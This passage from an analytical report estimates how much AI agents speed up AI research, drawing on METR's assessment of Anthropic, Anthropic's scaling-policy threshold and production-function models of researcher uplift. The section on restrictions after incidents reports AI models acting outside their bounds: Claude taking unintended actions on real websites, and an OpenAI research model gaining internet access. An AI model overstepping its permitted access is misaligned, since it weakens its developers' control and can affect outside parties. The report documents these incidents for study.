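| Chen and Stratton, agents | 23% more pull requests | No significant increase in completed work items or projects |
| Anthropic, social scientists | 14% more projects started | No significant increase in papers |

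For the social scientists, the simplest explanation is that six months is short for academic work. A project that began in May could easily become a paper the following year. The extra projects could also stall when the researchers have to interpret the results and write them up.

The trial probably understates how much an agent helps someone who uses it, because access changed people's habits only modestly. Of the researchers with free access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The control group could buy the same tools, and coding agents were spreading quickly, with regular use among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys doubling from 20% to 40% between March and October.

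Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. Faisal reports that they posted 27% more papers and that an automated grader rated their work more highly. Researchers who were randomly given access showed no clear gain in the number or quality of their papers over the same six months, so at least part of the difference probably reflects who adopts new tools early rather than the effect of the agents.

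### Separating the agent from its interface

None of these trials, surveys and field studies isolates the effect of interface control, and none randomly assigned people to the same agent with and without control of a screen. The Microsoft study comes closest, but it is about terminal agents, which differed from the older editor tools in more than their interface. Demirer and colleagues compare agents by how independently they work, but an unattended agent may do everything through code.

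In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT firm based in India to work with no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger set. The trial ran in August 2026, and its registration gives the design but no results. Each participant had seven hours for 14 programming tasks in an application that neither they nor the models had seen before. Everyone received the same tasks, so nobody could hold back the tasks best suited to AI, and the firm removed the employees' usual AI tools beforehand.

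The researchers also had the same models attempt every task alone. If a model scores as well by itself as it does with a programmer, the programmer adds little on those tasks. The same comparison could show whether an agent with screen control still needs a person to test an interface.

The design is biased against AI because the researchers dropped any task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, and AI would have saved the most time on those tasks. Automatic tests mark all the work, so the trial leaves out review by colleagues, which held up much of the extra code at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

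## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies have data that outside trials can't collect, including test scores for unreleased models and the computing power used to train them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study some of this data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is the main reason the faster pace continues. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

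### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

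The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A simple average would be misleading, because a weak model that took only easy tests could beat a strong one that took only hard tests. The index therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In a standard form of the theory, the expected score is

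score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method.

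Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting the scores over time, fitting one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and dividing the later slope by the earlier slope. The scale is arbitrary, so a score means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI explains that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

| METR's estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
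| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |

A ratio of 1.9 means Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in the year from October 2025. At a ratio of 1.1, it would have barely sped up, so the published scores can't establish a doubling without the other evidence METR saw.

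METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores a poorer guide to real progress.

A single unusually good model can also be mistaken for a faster trend. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, according to company figures in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on LessWrong. That is about five months of progress at the earlier rate. One such jump in a year would bring that year's gain to 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount, if nothing else changed. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the old trend.

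Results from unreleased models make a one-off jump less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that such a jump could explain the results from public models alone, but not those from unreleased ones. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the result.

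The best score on the public index was already growing almost twice as quickly after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR's comparison begins in March 2024, so its estimate is of further acceleration beyond that increase.

Even so, the index mostly measures work with clear answers. Anthropic's models could be getting better at such work twice as fast while their research judgement improves more slowly.

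### How much of the acceleration AI causes

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is very uncertain about this figure. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is the research speedup implied by METR's main estimate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Factors besides AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

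Readers can't check most of this reasoning. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI so much of the credit. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report. The redacted version also lacks the analysis of bottlenecks and, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, forecasts for future models.

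METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is an especially important omission. Readers can't see, for example, how METR assessed whether Anthropic has enough experiment compute to test all the ideas its researchers and agents produce.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain uncertain about it. Because unpaid outsiders examined the data, the estimate is more credible than a company's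 own claim, but nobody else can reproduce it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its plan for managing the risks of increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate.

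Zinner gives three conditions for the second route. The pace of progress must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended pace it has observed without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

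This threshold applies to how fast models improve, not to how productive researchers are. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noted that the earlier wording could mean either. Researchers would have to become more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress, since progress also depends on compute.

The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Zinner argues that expectations need to count because by the time benchmark trends clearly show acceleration, the company has already done the research that produced them.

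### From "well short" to "met"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and it had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Some of its other evidence wasn't public, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

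In April, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling of its progress, and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that Anthropic hasn't published the method behind this estimate.

By August, Anthropic was much closer to a twofold speedup. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

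METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The data couldn't settle the question, because the estimate was so close to two and there was so much uncertainty.

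In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. According to Mowshowitz, the model's system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

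Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Anthropic admitted in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

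On 10 November, a second amendment stated that Anthropic had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. The day before, it had said in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card covered only Mythos 5.2, while the filing took later models into account.

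The November filing adds little independent evidence of a doubling. It names no future models and doesn't give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects. Cotra goes further than the company and concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue certain goals in its published safety plans. According to Zinner, these plans include recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems.

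### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before the company introduced Claude Code in February 2025.

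Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa considers several reasons why:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 would reduce Anthropic's figure from eight to about 4.4.
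- People write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. METR's staff have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check.
- Programming with AI can be fun, so researchers may spend more time on it than their research justifies.
- The average covers everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. It would rise without anyone working faster if many occasional contributors dropped out of the count, though Kwa thinks this unlikely.

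Longer code probably explains only part of the increase. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa's impression is that later models aren't much wordier, so the further rise to eight times must have other causes. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researcher uplift at Anthropic.

One of Anthropic's own examples shows how hard it is to value the extra code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic wouldn't otherwise have spent four years on these fixes, so they were probably worth less than four years of ordinary work.

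Writing more code has created a bottleneck in human review at Anthropic, as it did at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before anyone can merge it. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude much of the low-value work that inflates other estimates.

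Anthropic finds the answer plausible but suspects the true figure was lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. Outsiders, including Redwood Research, have been more sceptical. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes questioning employees who have thought carefully about the effect, then correcting their answers for tasks they wouldn't have done without AI.

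Cotra reports a much higher figure from the autumn, when Anthropic staff were informally saying that internal models gave them an uplift of a factor of about 12. This is close to her rough calculation that AI must make researchers about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress. But she starts by assuming that the pace has doubled, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that it has.

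The twelvefold figure is weak evidence because it comes from informal reports, without a published sample or exact question, and enthusiastic users may be more likely to volunteer a number. It is also unclear whether people were estimating their gain in useful output or their speedup on the tasks they now choose to do. METR's 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speedup, and nobody has timed Anthropic's staff to check their estimates.

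The increase from 4 to 12 in about eight months could mean that newer models help much more, or it could come from asking different people a different question.

### Experiments and research judgement

Anthropic's internal tests support its statement in April that AI had sped up engineering more than research judgement. In one test, Claude has to make a program for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training runs would speed up far less, partly because the test's starting code leaves so much room for improvement.

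Another test measures how well Claude chooses what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which an employee had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude to suggest a next step based only on the work up to that point. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the employee's choice 64% of the time. Opus 4.5 scored 51%.

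Anthropic picked moments when employees had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the employee had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 42% of the time. Progress on this test is real, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

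Claude has also carried out a whole research project. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so it may be of limited use in building the next Claude.

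### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There appears to be no comparable public assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers includes both companies' models, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to their work.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, says that AI generates half of Google's new code. At Anthropic, the share is more than 80%. These figures don't measure speed, because a team could have AI write half of its code and still take just as long to produce the same amount.

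*My picture of the present in AI* suggests that many Google DeepMind staff could also have access to Anthropic's models through a deal over compute, which would make their speedup larger than expected from Google's own models alone. The essay puts the speedup of AI engineering at about 1.6x and the resulting research speedup at only 1.15x to 1.2x, far below METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR's finding may therefore not apply to the rest of the industry.

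### Coding and interface control

None of these figures separates interface control from coding. AECI combines hundreds of benchmarks into one number, the code count includes every merged line regardless of how the agent produced it, and the staff poll compared using Mythos Preview with using no AI.

Code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of only suggesting it for engineers to copy and paste. It rose faster in 2026, as models began to work for longer without help. This timing is consistent with a large benefit from letting an agent operate the computer, but the models were also becoming better programmers, and the data don't show how much each change contributed.

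An incident at Anthropic shows what an agent can do without a graphical interface. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found a debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says such work normally takes two or three days.

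### Restrictions after incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted what agents can access after some acted outside their bounds. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Developers can still use copies of websites, like those in OSWorld 2.0, but they must build and maintain these copies. The restrictions are therefore more likely to slow the development and testing of computer-use agents than engineers'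 everyday use of them.

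## From faster tasks to faster research

When an agent makes one part of research ten times faster, the overall pace of research may rise by 10% or nearly double, depending largely on how fast the rest of the work already is.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time and a share *f* of it becomes *s* times faster. That share now takes *f*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*, so

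speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help little if a program has to do some of its steps in order.

Nobody has measured how much of the time in AI research is spent operating a computer through its screen. If it were 10%, and an agent did that part ten times faster while nothing else changed, the whole project would be 1/(0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 1.10 times as fast. If the agent needed no time at all, the project would be 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as fast.

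Now suppose coding agents have already made the other 90% ten times faster. The project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, making it about 5.3 times as fast, and screen work takes up more than half of the remaining time. If an agent makes screen work ten times faster too, the project runs at ten times its original speed, which is 1.9 times as fast as with coding agents alone. The same agent added 10% to the project's speed before the other work got faster.

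| Speed of the other 90% | Whole project, screen work by hand | Whole project, screen work ten times faster | Gain from the screen agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 36 | 4.2 |

The value of interface control therefore depends on what else a company has automated. A slow agent also does more harm when everything else is fast. If the agent takes twice as long as a person to do the screen work and the project has to wait for it, the project in the fourth row drops from 5.3 times its original speed to 3.4 times.

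The share *f* has to include time spent waiting. If a form takes two minutes to fill in but sits for an hour until someone comes back from lunch, it accounts for 62 minutes of the project. An agent that starts on the form immediately and takes ten minutes to fill it in still saves 52 minutes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds an economic model of two ways a company can get more research out of AI. Greater efficiency lets it run more AI research on the same compute, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Under Amdahl's law, if people still have to do 10% of the work at their old speed, efficiency alone can't make the research more than 10 times as fast. Cutting that share to 5% raises the limit to 20 times. Learning to use a screen mostly improves capability, because it lets an agent do steps that it previously had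 to leave to a person.

### When people can change the mix of work

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, people do more of a kind of work when it takes less time. A researcher who can get a chart in one minute will ask for more charts, and some of them will be useful.

Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. For a researcher who produces code and everything else (plans, interpretations, papers), it is

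*Y* = *q*<sub>code</sub><sup>β</sup> × *q*<sub>other</sub><sup>1−β</sup>

where *Y* is useful research output, the *q*s are the quantities of the two inputs, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before they had AI. If β is one half, four times as much code with the same amount of everything else doubles the output. More code always helps, but each extra line helps less than the one before.

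The constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, is more general:

*Y* = [β *q*<sub>code</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − β) *q*<sub>other</sub><sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. At σ = 0, the inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, because a spare frame is useless without wheels. At σ = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if σ is above 1.

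If AI makes one kind of work *g* times faster per hour, and people then divide their time as well as possible, their output rises by a factor of

*U* = [β *g*<sup>σ−1</sup> + (1 − β)]<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. The table applies it to the screen-work example, in which 10% of the work becomes ten times faster.

| Elasticity σ | Gain if nothing else is automated | Gain if everything else is already ten times faster |
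|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.48 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.10 |

Automating other work raises the value of screen control only if the two are complements. In the Cobb-Douglas case the value stays the same, and if they are substitutes it falls, because people can do more of the automated work instead. Much screen work is close to the complements case. For example, a researcher can't make up for a missing storage request by writing more code. Testing a web page by hand is less of a complement, since a team can test a little or a lot, and will test more if an agent does the clicking.

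### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

Kwa uses these functions to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in code merged per person. Redwood Research interprets Anthropic's fourfold uplift figure to mean that technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. Such a gain is worth more than hiring four times as many people, because they would partly duplicate one another's work.

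In the Cobb-Douglas version, Kwa assumes that researchers spent half of their time on code before AI and that AI helps them with nothing else. If code output rises by a factor of *M*, uplift is *M*<sup>β</sup>, where β is the share of time they spent on code. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.83.

The CES version needs one more step, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much faster its staff write code per hour. What Anthropic published is how much code they produce. That is speed multiplied by time, and people change how much time they spend on code once it gets faster. Working through the best division of time gives

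*M* = *g*<sup>σ</sup> / *U*<sup>σ−1</sup>

For each value of σ, this equation and the one for *U* leave only one speed *g* that fits an eightfold increase.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

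Uplift barely changes from row to row because two effects offset each other. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers have little use for extra code and move their time elsewhere, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. That speed frees a lot of time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers move their time into coding, and a much smaller gain in speed explains the same output.

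That the two effects cancel almost perfectly is a coincidence of the number eight. Close to σ = 1, Kwa shows that the change in the logarithm of uplift is about

β(1 − β) × [−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when *M* = *e*² ≈ 7.4, and at *M* = 8 it is only 0.08. The estimate therefore stays within 3% of 2.83 for σ between 0.5 and 2.

The uplift estimate would depend much more on σ if we knew coding speed instead of code output. If Anthropic's staff wrote code eight times as fast per hour, uplift would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. This makes surveys that ask programmers how much faster they code hard to interpret, even if the answers are accurate.

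The eightfold increase also means Amdahl's law doesn't describe coding at Anthropic, provided the new lines are as useful as the old ones. If researchers spend half their time coding and each line requires a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because it would double the time available for that other work.

The estimate depends far more on the time share β than on the elasticity. Kwa set β to one half because that was roughly the median of what people found reasonable. At one third, the Cobb-Douglas estimate drops to 2.0, and at 70% it rises to 4.3.

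### Weaknesses in the eightfold figure

The estimate depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa also calculated a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. In one case, low-stakes code took up 70% of coding time before AI and is now 13.8 times as fast to write, while high-stakes code is only 2.4 times as fast, which gives an uplift of 2.4. Uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the time shares Kwa considers plausible.

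Correcting for wordier code lowers the estimate further. Kwa's correction cuts the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. The simple formula then gives 2.1, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.8 to 2.1.

Low-value code is harder to correct for. Production functions already allow for some of it, because they assume that people write the most useful code first. Kwa also argues that such code must have some value. Most people at METR write it less than 25 times as fast as they could by hand, so it is worth their time only if it is at least a twenty-fifth as valuable as the code they would otherwise have written. But that minimum is low enough to allow a large correction. If AI code is 1.8 times as wordy, and half of what remains after adjusting for that adds almost nothing, useful code has risen only 2.2-fold and uplift is about 1.5.

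The whole method also relies on how people spend their time to estimate the value of code. If they write code because it has become fun, or because managers notice it, the amount they produce is a weaker measure of its value. Kwa thinks this problem probably gets worse as agents improve, whereas the correction for wordiness is closer to fixed.

However, the estimate counts only AI's help with code. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone and notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. An uplift above two seems more likely than not, but that judgment depends on several guesses that Anthropic could replace with data, such as how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code anyone uses.

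### Adding compute

Faster researchers still have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)<sup>0.55</sup> × (growth in compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

This is again a Cobb-Douglas model, with labour and compute as the inputs and an exponent of 0.55 on labour. Holding compute at the level it would have reached anyway isolates the effect of AI. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of 2<sup>1/0.55</sup> ≈ 3.5. Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress is therefore compatible with an uplift above two.

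Compute is also growing, about threefold a year according to Kwa, and this alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year. If compute rose eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research effort would be 5.1 times as large, but only a factor of two would be a speedup from AI.

In the Amdahl's law example of screen work, the rule lowers the gain from a factor of 1.10 to 1.05 when nothing else is automated, and from 1.9 to 1.4 when everything else is ten times faster.

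Agents can also speed up research by making better use of compute. If they restart crashed runs at night and keep the machines busy, so that the number of useful experiments done on the same hardware rises by 10%, research goes about 1.04 times as fast. This is nearly as much as the project gains from making a tenth of its labour ten times faster, and it requires only an agent that runs when people aren't working.

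The exponents are guesses, and the estimated research speedup is sensitive to them. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gave compute a weight of about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. With those weights, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of only 1.4, and doubling the pace takes an eightfold uplift.

### Working backwards from a doubled pace

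Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and asks how much help the researchers must be getting from AI to produce that speedup.

A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it and on how well the training methods use that compute. Improvements in methods are often called compute multipliers, because a method that is twice as efficient has the same effect as twice the compute. Growth in capability is the sum of the two kinds of growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, compute multipliers have to supply all of the acceleration. Let *w* be the share of the original growth that came from better methods. To double the total, methods have to improve

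1 + 1/*w*

times as fast as before. With *w* at two thirds this is 2.5, and with *w* at one half it is 3. Cotra gives this same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

To convert the acceleration in methods into labour uplift, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. Labour then has an exponent of one half, so accelerating methods by a factor of 2 to 3 requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9, the square of that factor.

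She then raises the figure to about 10, because ideas get harder to find. Researchers who move twice as fast also use up the easy improvements twice as fast. Hiring and growth in compute made up for this at the old pace but don't at the new one, so AI has to help more every month to keep progress from slowing again.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that the efficiency of training methods and total research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. On that basis, methods can keep improving twice as fast only if effort grows ninefold a year. If compute and human staff still grow at their old rates and labour has an exponent of one half, the uplift from AI has to triple every six months. For example, an uplift of 4 would have to reach 12 half a year later. Cotra's 10 is reasonable by this standard, but it would soon be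 out of date.

But the starting figure matters a great deal because the calculation magnifies it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times, and stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The table repeats Cotra's first two steps for several starting figures. The lowest and highest assume that AI caused about 80% of the gains at 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's range.

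| Pace of capability progress due to AI | Pace at which methods improve | Uplift required, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 2.6 | 3.4 to 4.2 | 12 to 18 |

METR's own uncertainty therefore means the required uplift could be anywhere between about 2 and 18. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a twelvefold uplift, which fits Cotra's answer but would also fit much of this range.

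### Why 2.8 and 10 are both possible

Kwa's and Cotra's estimates appear to contradict each other. Under Kwa's rule, a tenfold uplift produces a 3.5-fold research speedup, while Cotra needs a tenfold uplift to explain a twofold speedup.

Much of the gap arises because Kwa and Cotra define doubling differently. Under Kwa's rule, an uplift of 3.5 doubles research effort, and Kwa compares the result directly with Anthropic's threshold for progress. Cotra points out that research effort improves only the methods, so it has to rise by more than capability does. If methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the required uplift is 5.3 to 7.4, even with Kwa's exponents. The rest of the gap comes from ideas getting harder to find. Cotra estimates that an uplift of 2.8 would have made capabilities advance only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

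The two estimates also differ in scope and date. Kwa estimates what coding agents contributed in the second quarter of 2026, counting no help on other work. Cotra's figure covers every use of AI in the autumn, after Anthropic had introduced stronger models internally. Both could be right if uplift more than tripled in about half a year. That would be very fast growth, but it is roughly what Cotra's argument about harder ideas requires.

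Neither estimate is a measurement of uplift. Kwa's depends on how valuable the extra code is. Any error in METR's assessment carries over to Cotra's, and most of the evidence for that assessment is redacted. Kwa's is easier to check because its inputs are ordinary company records.

### Does experiment compute cap the gain?

Both calculations combine labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas production function, which implies that a company with enough labour could do research at any speed on a fixed stock of chips. Many economists and AI researchers doubt this. They argue that machine learning is an experimental science, and that a million brilliant researchers with one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

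*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this idea to its extreme by treating experiment compute as the only input to better methods. Raising researchers' productivity would then make no difference. The paper adopts this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, so its use there isn't evidence that labour doesn't matter.

A CES function covers the cases in between. If labour and compute are complements, research speed approaches a ceiling however much labour a company adds. With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling is 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup>. The last column shows the ceilings that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates for a range of values of ρ. The other columns follow from the same formula.

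| Elasticity σ (ρ) | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 (−0.5) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 (−0.1) | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 (0) | 3.2 | 32 | none |

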